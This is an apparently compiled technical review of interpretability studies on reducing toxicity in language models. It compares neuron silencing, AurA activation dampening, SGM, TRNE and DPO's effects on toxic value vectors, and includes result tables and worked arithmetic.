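| Duan and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-2-medium | silence 500 neurons | Detoxify, first 10 tokens | about 0.48 | about 0.40 | about 17% | not given |
| Duan and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | silence 500 neurons | Detoxify, first 10 tokens | not given | 0.04 lower | perhaps 9% | not given |

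Subtracting one vector removed a larger share of the toxicity than silencing 500 neurons did, and the offsets on 36 neurons removed more than either, so the number of vectors does not explain the differences.

### Why silencing removes less

Whether the vectors are silenced or subtracted probably matters most. Neuron 770's value vector is the closest to the probe in GPT-2-medium, so it was almost certainly among the 500 that Duan and colleagues silenced. Silencing all 500 lowered the toxicity score by 0.08, while subtracting neuron 770's vector alone lowered it by 0.148, although on a different classifier. If both figures are roughly right, most of the subtraction's effect must come from lowering the scores of swear words that other neurons or the attention layers had made likely, rather than from undoing what neuron 770 does.

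Silencing the 500 neurons is the fairer test of what they themselves contribute, and it suggests that they account for about a sixth of the toxicity in GPT-2-medium. This estimate is uncertain because other neurons may compensate for the silenced ones, and Duan and colleagues do not report the effect of silencing 500 random neurons.

Many of the silenced neurons were probably the wrong ones, because most of the 100 closest to the probe in GPT-2-medium have a slightly negative average activation, so silencing them removes little toxicity on most texts. Li and colleagues left such neurons out in mGPT, but they also used a different operation, so their result doesn't show how much leaving them out helped.

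Neurons further down the ranking are also less likely to be toxic, and silencing harmless ones would damage the model without making it less toxic. Together with the negative activations, this could explain the rebound, although neither paper tests whether it does.

Silencing also has a fixed maximum strength. Lee and colleagues increased their subtractions until perplexity rose by about 1.6 to 1.9 points, and a larger multiplier would probably have lowered toxicity further. Neither of the two later papers reports perplexity alongside its suppression scores, so silencing may have changed the model less than subtraction did. A fair comparison would match the edits by perplexity, but that could require silencing thousands of neurons.

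The test also accounts for part of the gap. Duan and colleagues trained a DPO model by following the 2024 set-up, and on their test it lowered GPT-2-medium's score from 0.480 to 0.363. This drop of 0.117 is less than half the 0.245 that Lee and colleagues measured for their own DPO model. Relative to the reduction each team got from DPO, silencing achieved up to about two thirds and subtracting neuron 770's vector achieved 60%, so the two edits look about equally effective by this measure.

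This comparison probably makes silencing look more effective relative to training than it is, however. Duan and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs of texts, whereas Lee and colleagues stopped after about 6,700. The smaller run raised perplexity by less than 0.2 and the larger one by 1.6, so the smaller run was likely a weaker edit and easier to match. These figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from Detoxify and the shorter continuations.

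Qwen3-0.6B-Base may have responded even less than GPT-2-medium because its gated MLP layers allow strongly negative activations. Duan and colleagues list three Qwen3 vectors that point away from the probe, and all three have obscenities at the bottom of their vocabulary projections. For neuron 2198 of layer 22, the top tokens include "heed" and "stable", while the bottom ones are sh\*t, f\*ck, f\*cking, b\*\*ch and d\*ck. The bottom tokens of these three vectors are more uniformly obscene than the tokens listed for the three vectors that count as toxic, which include words like "albums" and "kinda".

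A ranking by similarity to the probe puts vectors that point in the opposite direction at the very end, even if they promote toxic words just as strongly when their activations are negative. Silencing the top 500 therefore leaves these reversed vectors untouched. Duan and colleagues conclude from the small reduction in toxicity that nontoxic vectors can combine to recreate toxic content. In Qwen3, part of that content may instead come from the reversed vectors. Silencing the neurons at both ends of the ranking, each only when its activation pushes toward toxic words, would show how much the reversed vectors contribute.

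## Does it work better to pick neurons by when they fire?

A toxic value vector affects the output only when its neuron fires, and many of the 500 neurons that Duan and colleagues silenced in GPT-2-medium probably stayed close to zero on toxic text. Another approach is to choose neurons by their activations, regardless of their value vectors. Researchers feed a model texts labelled toxic or non-toxic and pick the neurons whose activations distinguish the two, which they call expert neurons. AurA, the best-known method of this kind, reduced measured toxicity by between a quarter and a half in seven open models, usually with a small increase in perplexity. It is hard to say whether AurA works better than choosing neurons by their value vectors, because its developers used a different test.

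### Scoring a neuron as a toxicity detector

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treated each neuron as a classifier. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset through a model and recorded each neuron's highest response to any token in each comment. They measured this response before the activation function, so in GPT-2 it is the match between the residual stream and the neuron's key vector.

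They scored each neuron by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text draws a higher response from the neuron than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Suppose three toxic texts give responses of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.9, and four non-toxic texts give 3.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. There are 12 pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic text. The 4.0 is higher than all four non-toxic responses, the 2.5 is higher than three and the 0.9 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1 and one no better than chance scores about 0.5, whatever the share of toxic texts in the sample.

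With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, chance alone spreads the scores of neurons unrelated to toxicity around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so half of them score slightly above 0.5. Taking a neuron's highest response in each comment also makes its score sensitive to length, since a longer comment has more tokens on which the neuron might fire. If one group of comments were longer than the other, the scores of all neurons would shift.

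### AurA's rule

AurA leaves a neuron alone if its AUROC is 0.5 or less. Otherwise it multiplies the neuron's response by

s = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5) = 2 × (1 − AUROC)

The neuron in the example, with an AUROC of 0.75, keeps half of its response. An AUROC of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.2, and an AUROC of 0.51 gives 0.98, which leaves the response almost unchanged. Because the AUROC sets the factor, nobody has to choose how many neurons to edit or how strongly. Suau and colleagues say that strong experts are "almost muted", but the lowest factors they found were roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Even the best experts therefore had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 and kept roughly a fifth or more of their response.

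Because the scaling comes before the activation function, it isn't quite the same as scaling the activation. With GPT-2's GELU and a factor of 0.5, a response of 3 now gives an activation of 1.40 instead of 3.00, close to half. But a response of −3 now gives −0.10 instead of almost zero. So a neuron that was almost inactive on a harmless text now subtracts a little of its value vector there.

In gated models, AurA scores the gate and the other input projection separately and may scale both. If the gate projection is 3 and the other is 2, SwiGLU gives an activation of about 5.7. Halving both reduces it to about 1.2, a fifth of its original value, so the edit is much stronger than either scaling factor suggests.

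AurA also reads and scales the entries of each MLP layer's output, which are not neurons in the sense used so far. Suau and colleagues included every linear layer outside attention, and one of these is the projection that writes the vector the MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Each unit of this projection is one entry of that vector. Scaling the unit shrinks the same entry in every value vector of the layer, so the method can weaken value vectors whose own neurons it never selected. In GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, each layer has 6,400 neurons and 1,600 of these output entries.

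All of these changes amount to multiplying rows of the weights and bias terms by s, so AurA can be a permanent edit that needs no extra code.

### Results by model

For the main test, Suau and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* instead of using its challenge set. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. An open classifier based on the language model RoBERTa replaced Perspective for judging toxicity. The score is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. The silencing columns show results from setting the best experts' responses to zero. The number of experts was tuned for each model to remove as much toxicity as possible while raising perplexity by less than 2 points.

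| Model | Toxicity, unedited | AurA | Silencing | Perplexity, unedited | AurA | Silencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.389 | 7.39 | 7.63 | 7.38 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.341 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.78 |
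| Llama-2-7b | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

AurA's reductions in toxicity range from 24% in GPT2-XL to 54% in Mistral-7B. It worked less well on the larger model in both families with two sizes, cutting toxicity by 53% in Falcon-7B and 38% in Falcon-40B, and by 44% in MPT-7B and 39% in MPT-30B.

In the instruction-tuned model Falcon-7B-instruct, AurA lowered the score from 0.385 to 0.175. Adding a request for polite text before the prompt reduced it by a factor of only 1.28 on average, and combining the two reduced it by a factor of 2.35. AurA also roughly halved the toxicity that hostile instructions produced. Told to say nothing nice about giraffes, the unedited model wrote that they are stupid and ugly, while the edited model wrote that they are large, hoofed mammals. AurA failed on two instructions that asked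 for foolish and unethical text. Suau and colleagues attribute this to the Jigsaw comments, which are better examples of insults than of unethical text.

Five annotators also judged AurA's output, a check that the main studies of toxic value vectors did not include. For 100 prompts per model, they compared continuations with and without AurA. On average they found the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases, the original less toxic in 14%, and no difference in the rest. For GPT2-XL the split was 28% to 23%, which is hardly an improvement. They also judged the AurA version less coherent with the prompt in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. Llama-2-7b did worst, with the AurA version less coherent in 50% of cases and more coherent in 7%. This loss of coherence is larger than perplexity on Wikipedia text would suggest.

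Some models also got worse at factual recall. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, Falcon-7B fell from 38.2% to 22.7% and MPT-7B from 27.5% to 18.1%. Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, which counts "The Orioles come from Baltimore" as wrong when the expected answer is "Baltimore". Accepting such answers reduced Falcon-7B's loss from 15.5 points to about 9, which is still considerable. The average over five reasoning tasks, including TriviaQA, hides much of this loss because scores on another of the tasks, TruthfulQA, went up.

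### Silencing the same neurons

Suau and colleagues compared dampening and silencing most closely in MPT-7B. Silencing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity above 1,000, which means the model no longer produced usable text. This is expected if about half of all unrelated neurons score above the threshold by chance. AurA could edit the same neurons because it changes most of them only slightly.

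Silencing a well-chosen number of top experts lowered toxicity by a factor of 1.1. Beyond about 2,000 silenced experts, toxicity rose again along with perplexity, similar to the rebound Duan and colleagues saw in GPT-2-medium. Halving the responses of the top experts worked up to about 4,000 of them, and it lowered toxicity by a factor of up to 2.3 while raising perplexity by 0.92. AurA lowered toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34. The tuned version removed more toxicity than AurA, but someone has to search for the best number of experts and strength for every model.

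In Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B, by contrast, silencing removed more toxicity than AurA at a similar or lower perplexity, and in Mistral-7B it cut the toxicity score by 73%. But silencing also lowered Llama-2-7b's TriviaQA score from 49.0% to 31.8%, while AurA left it at 46.4%. Suau and colleagues suggest that these models' SwiGLU layers may be involved but leave the explanation open.

Choosing neurons by when they fire may also catch the reversed vectors, which a ranking by similarity to a toxicity probe misses. The gate of such a neuron still opens on toxic text, so the neuron can have a high AUROC. That could be why silencing experts had a large effect in Mistral-7B while silencing the neurons closest to a probe had little effect in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, though the tests, models and numbers of neurons all differ. In the GPT-2 family, silencing experts was no more effective than silencing neurons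 chosen by their value vectors. Silencing experts lowered GPT2-XL's score by 9%, while silencing the 500 neurons chosen by their value vectors lowered GPT-2-medium's by about 17% on a different test.

### Does a detector of toxicity also cause it?

A high AUROC is evidence about what a neuron responds to. If a neuron fires whenever the text so far contains an insult, its value vector might promote more insults, promote words such as "sorry" and "rude", or promote no recognisable words but still be used by later layers. AurA dampens the neuron in all three cases, which would make the model more toxic in the second. A neuron could also add a little of an obscene vector on toxic and harmless texts alike. Its AUROC would be near 0.5, so AurA would not dampen it.

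A neuron that responds to a swear word already in the text fires only after the model has written that word, so dampening the neuron can affect what follows but can't prevent the first swear word.

As a control, Suau and colleagues dampened random neurons in MPT-7B. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed, and they conclude that the experts generate toxicity. The control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have reduced toxicity as much, which the silencing experiments of Duan and colleagues left open. But it doesn't show how the experts affect toxicity. Language models tend to continue a text in the tone in which it began. If dampening the experts makes the model register an insulting prompt less clearly, the continuation will be milder even if none of those neurons promotes offensive words.

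AurA worked better on prompts that scored 0.5 or less for toxicity than on toxic prompts. In Falcon-7B it lowered the score by a factor of 3.3 on the less toxic prompts and by only 1.4 on the toxic ones. Some of the difference comes from the measure, since a prompt that yields many toxic texts in 25 attempts will still yield at least one after a large reduction. Even so, the result suggests that the experts help to start toxic text and not only to continue it, because AurA should work best on toxic prompts if the experts only responded to toxicity already in the text.

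Dampening seems to impair how the model processes toxic text. Across six categories of Jigsaw comments and all seven models, AurA raised perplexity by a median of 193. Mistral-7B's perplexity on toxic comments went from 168 to 299, and Llama-2-7b's from 57 to about 3,850. Suau and colleagues count this as a success because the model now assigns such text a lower probability. It could be a defect in a model that also has to moderate comments or summarise a harassment complaint. Their benchmarks don't test whether the edited model can tell toxic text from harmless text, so the size of any such defect is unknown.

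There is indirect evidence from other concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) halved the responses of expert neurons for 14 classes of text. The model's accuracy on the remaining classes fell, so the neurons evidently had other uses, but it fell notably less when the edit applied only inside the range of activations linked to the target class. In *Redefining Experts* (2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue more broadly that methods acting on individual neurons are unstable, depend on context and often damage the model's language abilities.

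### AurA on later text models

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), a team also at Apple that included Suau, retested AurA on two newer gated models in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. With 1,000 prompts and one continuation for each, AurA lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 2.12% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.90% in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 0.2 points. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B as a second judge of toxicity, the rates were higher and fell proportionally less, from 13.4% to 9.0% in Gemma and from 15.0% to 8.1% in Llama.

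Other edits reduced toxicity more than AurA did. Linear-AcT scales and shifts each activation so that activations on toxic text are distributed like those on non-toxic text, whereas AurA only scales them. Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.3 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AurA. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. Simply shifting activations by the difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages did about as well. Thus knowing how far a neuron's response moves on toxic text seems at least as useful as knowing how reliably it moves. These methods also act on attention or normalization outputs, so their larger reductions are weak evidence about MLP neurons.

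### Image-and-text models

*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) adapts AurA to models that take both images and text. It keeps the formula 2 × (1 − AUROC) and the threshold of 0.5, and edits the MLP layers that process image and text tokens together. The main change is the data used to score the neurons, which consists of 2,163 harmful images, each paired with a toxic response and a safe version of that response rewritten by GPT-4.

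The test prompts include instructions to describe a picture in profane, aggressive language. GPT-4, with human checks, judged an average of 45.0% of responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, to be harmful before the edit and 4.5% after it. With a rival method that rewrites unsafe answers, more responses were harmful than with SGM, and the model refused to answer 41% of the time, compared with 0.2% for SGM.

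The tenfold reduction is probably weaker evidence of how the edit would work in other situations. Three of the four tested models had written the toxic responses in the scoring data, in response to the same kind of instructions used in the test, so although the test images were new, the neurons had been selected for almost the same task. Wang and colleagues note that their evidence mostly concerns explicit toxicity, and that they did not measure how the edit affects harmless discussion of sensitive subjects.

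They also applied an AurA edit calculated from text alone to LLaVA-1.5-7B. It reached the same harmful rate as SGM, 6% on 313 test examples, but it did more damage:

| | AurA from text only | SGM |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 6% | 6% |
| Average length in tokens | 41.2 | 92.3 |
| Responses under 50 tokens | 161 of 313 | 3 of 313 |
| Score kept on MM-Vet | 78.7% | 92.9% |

MM-Vet tests general skills such as recognising objects and reading text in pictures. The two edits use the same rule on the same layers, so the whole difference comes from the examples used to score the neurons. Whether a neuron counts as an expert on toxicity therefore depends a good deal on which examples it has to tell apart. Many of the neurons that distinguish insulting comments from ordinary ones apparently also help LLaVA keep describing a picture.

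### Scaling a few pathways in small models

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, May 2026) moves from single neurons to layers. Beniwal and Singh tested five models with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters: TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their first method, Meow2X, averages the activations of each attention block and MLP layer separately over 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts, then sums the absolute differences between the two averages. It picks the layers with the largest totals and scales down their entire output.

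Their second method, TRNE, edits the weights and comes closer to the subject of value vectors. Let k be the list of a layer's average neuron activations at the end of toxic texts, and δ the difference between k and the same list for neutral texts. Multiplying each value vector by its neuron's entry in δ and summing gives a vector D, the average difference in what the layer writes. For a text with activations m, the edited layer then writes

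MLP(x) − α × D × (k · m) / |k|²

where α sets the strength. Beniwal and Singh say that this removes D on toxic inputs and leaves neutral ones unchanged. That holds only if neutral activations are perpendicular to k. The average neutral text has activations k − δ, for which the last factor is 1 − (k · δ)/|k|². Since the neutral texts were paraphrases of the toxic ones, δ is probably small compared with k, and the factor is then close to 1. In that case TRNE subtracts nearly the same vector from every text, and the selectivity mostly disappears.

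Two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, evaluated the results. The table gives four of the highlighted settings for MLP layers, with the share of unsafe texts before and after.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength α | Llama Guard | PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 5 | 2 | 0.4% → 0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5 | 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
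| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 10 | 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10 | 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |

The two classifiers disagree so widely that the choice between them affects the results more than the edit does. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 texts per setting, so the "complete" elimination in Gemma would be a reduction from two unsafe texts to none. Unedited Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 37.8% in one row of the paper's table and 39.8% in another, so a drop of 3.4 points in Gemma could easily be chance. TinyLlama's drop of 14.8 points is too large to be chance. At a strength of 20 on ten layers, Llama's unsafe rate fell to zero on both classifiers, but perplexity rose to 9,297 and the text was incoherent.

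In their conclusion, Beniwal and Singh report an average reduction of 25%, say that the five pathways with the highest activation ratios are enough, and claim that larger models respond better to targeted edits. The tables don't support the last claim. TinyLlama, the smallest of the five models, has the largest drop on PolyGuard, by a third, while the drops in the other three are between 12% and 15%. AurA's results on models with 7 to 40 billion parameters also count against it. The 25% figure can't be traced to particular models because the tables give toxicity rates for TRNE but only perplexity for Meow2X. The study has no human ratings and no direct comparison with AurA or any other method.

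### How many neurons the methods touch

AurA and SGM edit far more of the model than the search for toxic value vectors identifies. The totals below are calculated from the layer sizes listed in the studies or, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from its 8,192 neurons per layer.

| Method and model | Units it could edit | Units it edits |
|---|---|---|
| AurA, MPT-7B | 655,360 | all with AUROC above 0.5, perhaps about half |
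| Silencing experts, MPT-7B | 655,360 | up to about 2,000 (0.3%) before toxicity rises |
| Halving experts, MPT-7B | 655,360 | about 4,000 (0.6%) |
| SGM, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 835,584 | all with AUROC above 0.5 |
| TRNE, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 229,376 | all 40,960 neurons in five layers |

The estimate of about half for AurA assumes that most units have nothing to do with toxicity. Wang and colleagues report a higher share of units above the threshold in LLaVA than is typical of text models. They suspect that combining images with text makes a model more prone to toxicity. A simpler explanation may be that their toxic and safe responses differ so much in wording that many neurons respond to the difference.

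None of these studies measured how many of the selected neurons have toxic value vectors. For AurA and SGM, simply counting them would mean little, because a set that contains about half the model's neurons will contain about half of any other list by chance. The overlap would be informative among the strongest experts, such as the 2,000 in MPT-7B whose silencing still lowered toxicity. The top and bottom tokens of their value vectors would show whether these neurons promote offensive words or mainly respond to them.

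## Does preference training reduce toxicity by quieting these vectors?

Developers usually make a model less toxic by training it on better and worse answers, not by editing its neurons. Lee and colleagues looked for toxic value vectors to explain how one such method, DPO, works, and concluded that it leaves the vectors in the model but makes their neurons fire less. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in four models, in a study finalized in November 2025. By their measure, the drop in toxic neurons' firing accounts for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. Much of the rest may come from small changes to a large share of the model's neurons, but the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

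### Training on pairs of texts

DPO needs pairs of texts that continue the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs with sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 wrote each preferred text by always choosing its most probable token. For the rejected text, a method called PPLM nudged GPT-2's internal state while it wrote, so that the toxicity probe scored the result as more toxic. Training then adjusts the weights to lower

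loss = −log σ(β × (log P − log N))

P is the probability that the model gives the preferred text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. N is the same ratio for the rejected text. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1 in both studies.

Before training, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the rejected text 10,000 times less probable and leaves the preferred text's probability unchanged, log P − log N rises to 9.2 and the loss falls by about half, to 0.33. If the rejected text has 64 tokens, each token only has to become about 13% less probable, so a model can satisfy the objective with small changes everywhere.

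The table shows the effect of DPO in the two studies. The studies used different toxicity classifiers, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Study | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | Lee and colleagues | 0.453 → 0.208 | 21.7 → 23.3 | 0.193 → 0.195 |
| Llama-2-7b | Lee and colleagues | 0.359 → 0.138 | 6.1 → 6.6 | 0.227 → 0.194 |
| GPT-2-medium | Yang and colleagues | 0.545 → 0.210 | 21.8 → 23.3 | 0.193 → 0.195 |
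| Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 0.496 → 0.241 | 7.0 → 14.7 | 0.225 → 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yang and colleagues | 0.488 → 0.245 | 100 → 172 | 0.231 → 0.228 |
| Mistral-7B | Yang and colleagues | 0.507 → 0.191 | 5.8 → 7.5 | 0.221 → 0.223 |

DPO roughly halved toxicity or did better in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B it also doubled perplexity, a cost that the F1 score barely registers.

### A shift in the residual stream

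Preference training hardly changed the weights of GPT-2-medium. Lee and colleagues compared every parameter before and after training and found cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout. The toxic value vectors and their key vectors were nearly unchanged. Yet when the trained model continued the 1,199 challenge prompts, the average activations of the five toxic neurons they plotted, including neuron 770 of layer 19, were lower than before training. On the 295 prompts after which the original model outputs "sh\*t", the logit lens showed that token rising much less through the layers than it had before training.

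A GPT-2 neuron's activation is f(x · k), where x is the residual stream and k the key vector. If k is the same and the activation falls, x must have changed. Call the change δ, the residual stream of the trained model minus that of the original model just before the MLP layer. The match with the key becomes

(x + δ) · k = x · k + δ · k

Suppose the match was 3 and δ · k is −3.5. The new match is −0.5, and under GELU the activation falls from 3.00 to −0.15. The neuron goes quiet even though its own weights have not changed. Lee and colleagues call the set of residual streams that make a neuron fire its activation region, and they describe DPO as learning an offset that makes the residual stream avoid the toxic regions.

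They illustrated this with a plot of residual streams at layer 19 from both models on the same prompts. The trained model's points lie to one side of the original model's, and neuron 770 activates less on them. The shift is weaker evidence than it appears, because one axis of the plot is the average difference between the two models, and two sets of points with different averages must separate along it. The drop in neuron 770's activation is stronger evidence because the choice of axis doesn't guarantee it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern at layers 12, 13 and 18, which contain the next three vectors most similar to the probe.

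### How small changes add up

The offset δ has to come from earlier layers. A neuron there used to write m v into the residual stream, and after training it writes m′v′. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

m′v′ − m v = m × (v′ − v) + (m′ − m) × v′

The first part comes from the change in the value vector and the second from the change in the activation. For every neuron below layer 19, Lee and colleagues measured the angle between v′ − v and δ. Most of the value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to δ, increasingly so in the layers closest to layer 19. This is unexpected, since together they are supposed to produce δ.

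This happens because m is usually negative. Most GPT-2 neurons are inactive on a given token, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation. Multiplying a change that points away from δ by a negative m gives a contribution that points toward δ.

Each contribution is tiny, but the 19 layers below layer 19 have 77,824 neurons. Suppose 87% of them, the share of neurons with a negative average activation in GPT-2-medium, have an activation of −0.1, and each value vector moves by the same small amount exactly opposite to δ. The contributions then add up to a shift about 6,800 times as long as the change to any one vector. If the value vectors had moved in unrelated directions instead, most of the contributions would cancel, and the total shift would be about 26 times as long as one vector's change.

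Gradient descent would produce this pattern even if the value vectors had no connection to toxicity. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for a value vector v with activation m is then m × g, so one plain training step of size η changes v by −η m g and the neuron's contribution to the output by m × (−η m g) = −η m² g. Since m² cannot be negative, every value vector's update moves the output in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the sign of its activation. Both studies also used the RMSprop optimizer, which enlarges the updates of weights whose gradients are usually small, so the value vector of a nearly inactive neuron can change about as much as that of a highly active one.

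Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because this kind of training commonly includes a KL-divergence term, which penalizes the model for giving different probabilities from the original. They contrast this with Jain and others (2023), who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks without such a penalty and found changes concentrated in the late layers. The explanation is plausible, but the penalty applies to the model's predictions and limits the weights only indirectly. A learning rate of one millionth and early stopping would also keep the changes small. Yang and colleagues, who used a learning rate ten times higher and a KL weight between 0.02 and 0.1, still found cosine similarities of 0.99 for the value vectors. Neither study trained a model without the penalty for comparison.

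An offset also affects the output directly. Whatever the early layers add to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so δ changes the score of every token w by e(w) · δ. If δ points away from the obscenities, swear words become less likely even where no toxic neuron was firing, much as they do when one subtracts a toxic vector. Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons fired less after DPO, but not how much of the drop in toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 came from that reduced firing.

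### Closed gates in Llama-2

In Llama-2-7b, DPO cut toxicity by 62%, a little more than in GPT-2-medium, but Lee and colleagues did not find earlier value vectors moving against the offset. For the three most toxic neurons, including neuron 5447 of layer 19, they split the activation into its two factors, f(g · x) and u · x. The averages of both factors were lower after training. Because the factors multiply, moderate drops in both combine into a large drop in activation. For example, if f(g · x) falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and u · x falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the activation falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

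This explains how the neurons went quiet but not why the gates closed. The gate vectors barely changed, so something must have shifted the residual stream here too. The missing pattern may not reflect much difference between the models. In GPT-2 most activations are negative, so most value vectors have to move against δ to help produce it. In gated models such as Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the neurons have a positive average activation. If Llama-2 is similar, half of the value vector changes that help produce δ would point along it and half against it, and a plot of the angles would show nothing unusual.

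The capability to write toxic text remained in both models after DPO, and Lee and colleagues could reactivate it.

### Patching the toxic neurons

To measure how much the quieter neurons contribute, Yang and colleagues set only the toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations. If DPO works by quieting these neurons, the patched model should be nearly as non-toxic as the DPO-trained one. They patched the neurons for the 256 value vectors closest to the toxicity probe, then repeated the test with the smaller sets whose top tokens GPT-4o had judged toxic.

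In GPT-2-medium, the unedited model scored 0.545, the patched model 0.465 and the DPO model 0.210. The share of DPO's reduction that the 256 neurons reproduce is therefore

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 23.9%

| Model | Unedited | 256 neurons patched | DPO | Share of DPO's reduction | Share from the token-based set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
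| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |

In GPT-2-medium, where the explanation originated, the 59 neurons with toxic top tokens produce most of the effect of all 256. In Mistral-7B, the 14 such neurons have almost no effect. Nearly all of the effect there comes from vectors that are close to the probe but have no offensive word among their top ten tokens.

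The smallest shares are too small to rank. Detoxify scores tend to lie near 0 or 1, so the drop of 0.006 in Gemma-2-2B amounts to only about seven less toxic continuations out of 1,199. The Mistral figure is also uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the DPO version of that model, 0.191 in the main table and 0.221 in an appendix. With the appendix score, the share would be 18.2%.

Earlier versions of this research report 31.8% and 4.9%, but neither is an earlier estimate of the 23.9%, because neither measures the drop in toxicity from patching 256 neurons. The 31.8% is the share of the change along the probe direction that came from dampened toxic neurons, summed neuron by neuron without patching. This sum covers only the direct path to the last layer, while a toxicity score depends on which words the model writes, so the same neurons can account for different shares of the change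 along the probe and the drop in toxicity.

Patching measures how much DPO used these neurons in one training run, but not the most that suppressing them could achieve. DPO may have only partly suppressed a neuron that could be silenced altogether or pushed below zero. Li and colleagues removed 82% of the measured toxicity in mGPT by applying offsets to 36 neurons, and those offsets were far larger than any change DPO would make to a neuron.

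The patch may even overstate how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons, because the replacement value is an average. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and −0.1 on the rest, which gives an average of about 0. If DPO halved its bursts, the average would still be about 0, and the patch would remove the bursts entirely. Patching neurons that rarely fire is therefore close to silencing them. That may be why patching GPT-2-medium reduced toxicity by 0.080, which matches the 0.08 reduction that Duan and colleagues got from silencing 500 neurons, using the same classifier but a shorter continuation. Even so, the patch leaves about three quarters of DPO's effect unexplained in GPT-2-medium, and almost all of it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

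### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues went on to measure what every neuron does along the probe direction. A neuron's push toward toxicity is its activation times the part of its value vector that lies along the probe's weights W:

push = m × (v · W) / |W|

They averaged the activations over the generated tokens, computed the push before and after DPO, and kept the neurons whose push decreased. They sorted these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector was toxic (v · W above zero) or anti-toxic (v · W below zero), and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. The table uses invented numbers to show how the push can decrease in each group.

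| Value vector | Activation before DPO | v · W / \|W\| | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | positive | +0.1 | 2 → 1 | +0.2 → +0.1 |
| anti-toxic | negative | −0.1 | −2 → −1 | +0.2 → +0.1 |
| toxic | negative | +0.1 | −1 → −2 | −0.1 → −0.2 |
| anti-toxic | positive | −0.1 | 1 → 2 | −0.1 → −0.2 |

The neurons in the first two rows pushed toward toxicity before preference training and do so less after it. Those in the last two rows already pushed away from toxicity and do so more strongly after training. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the first row.

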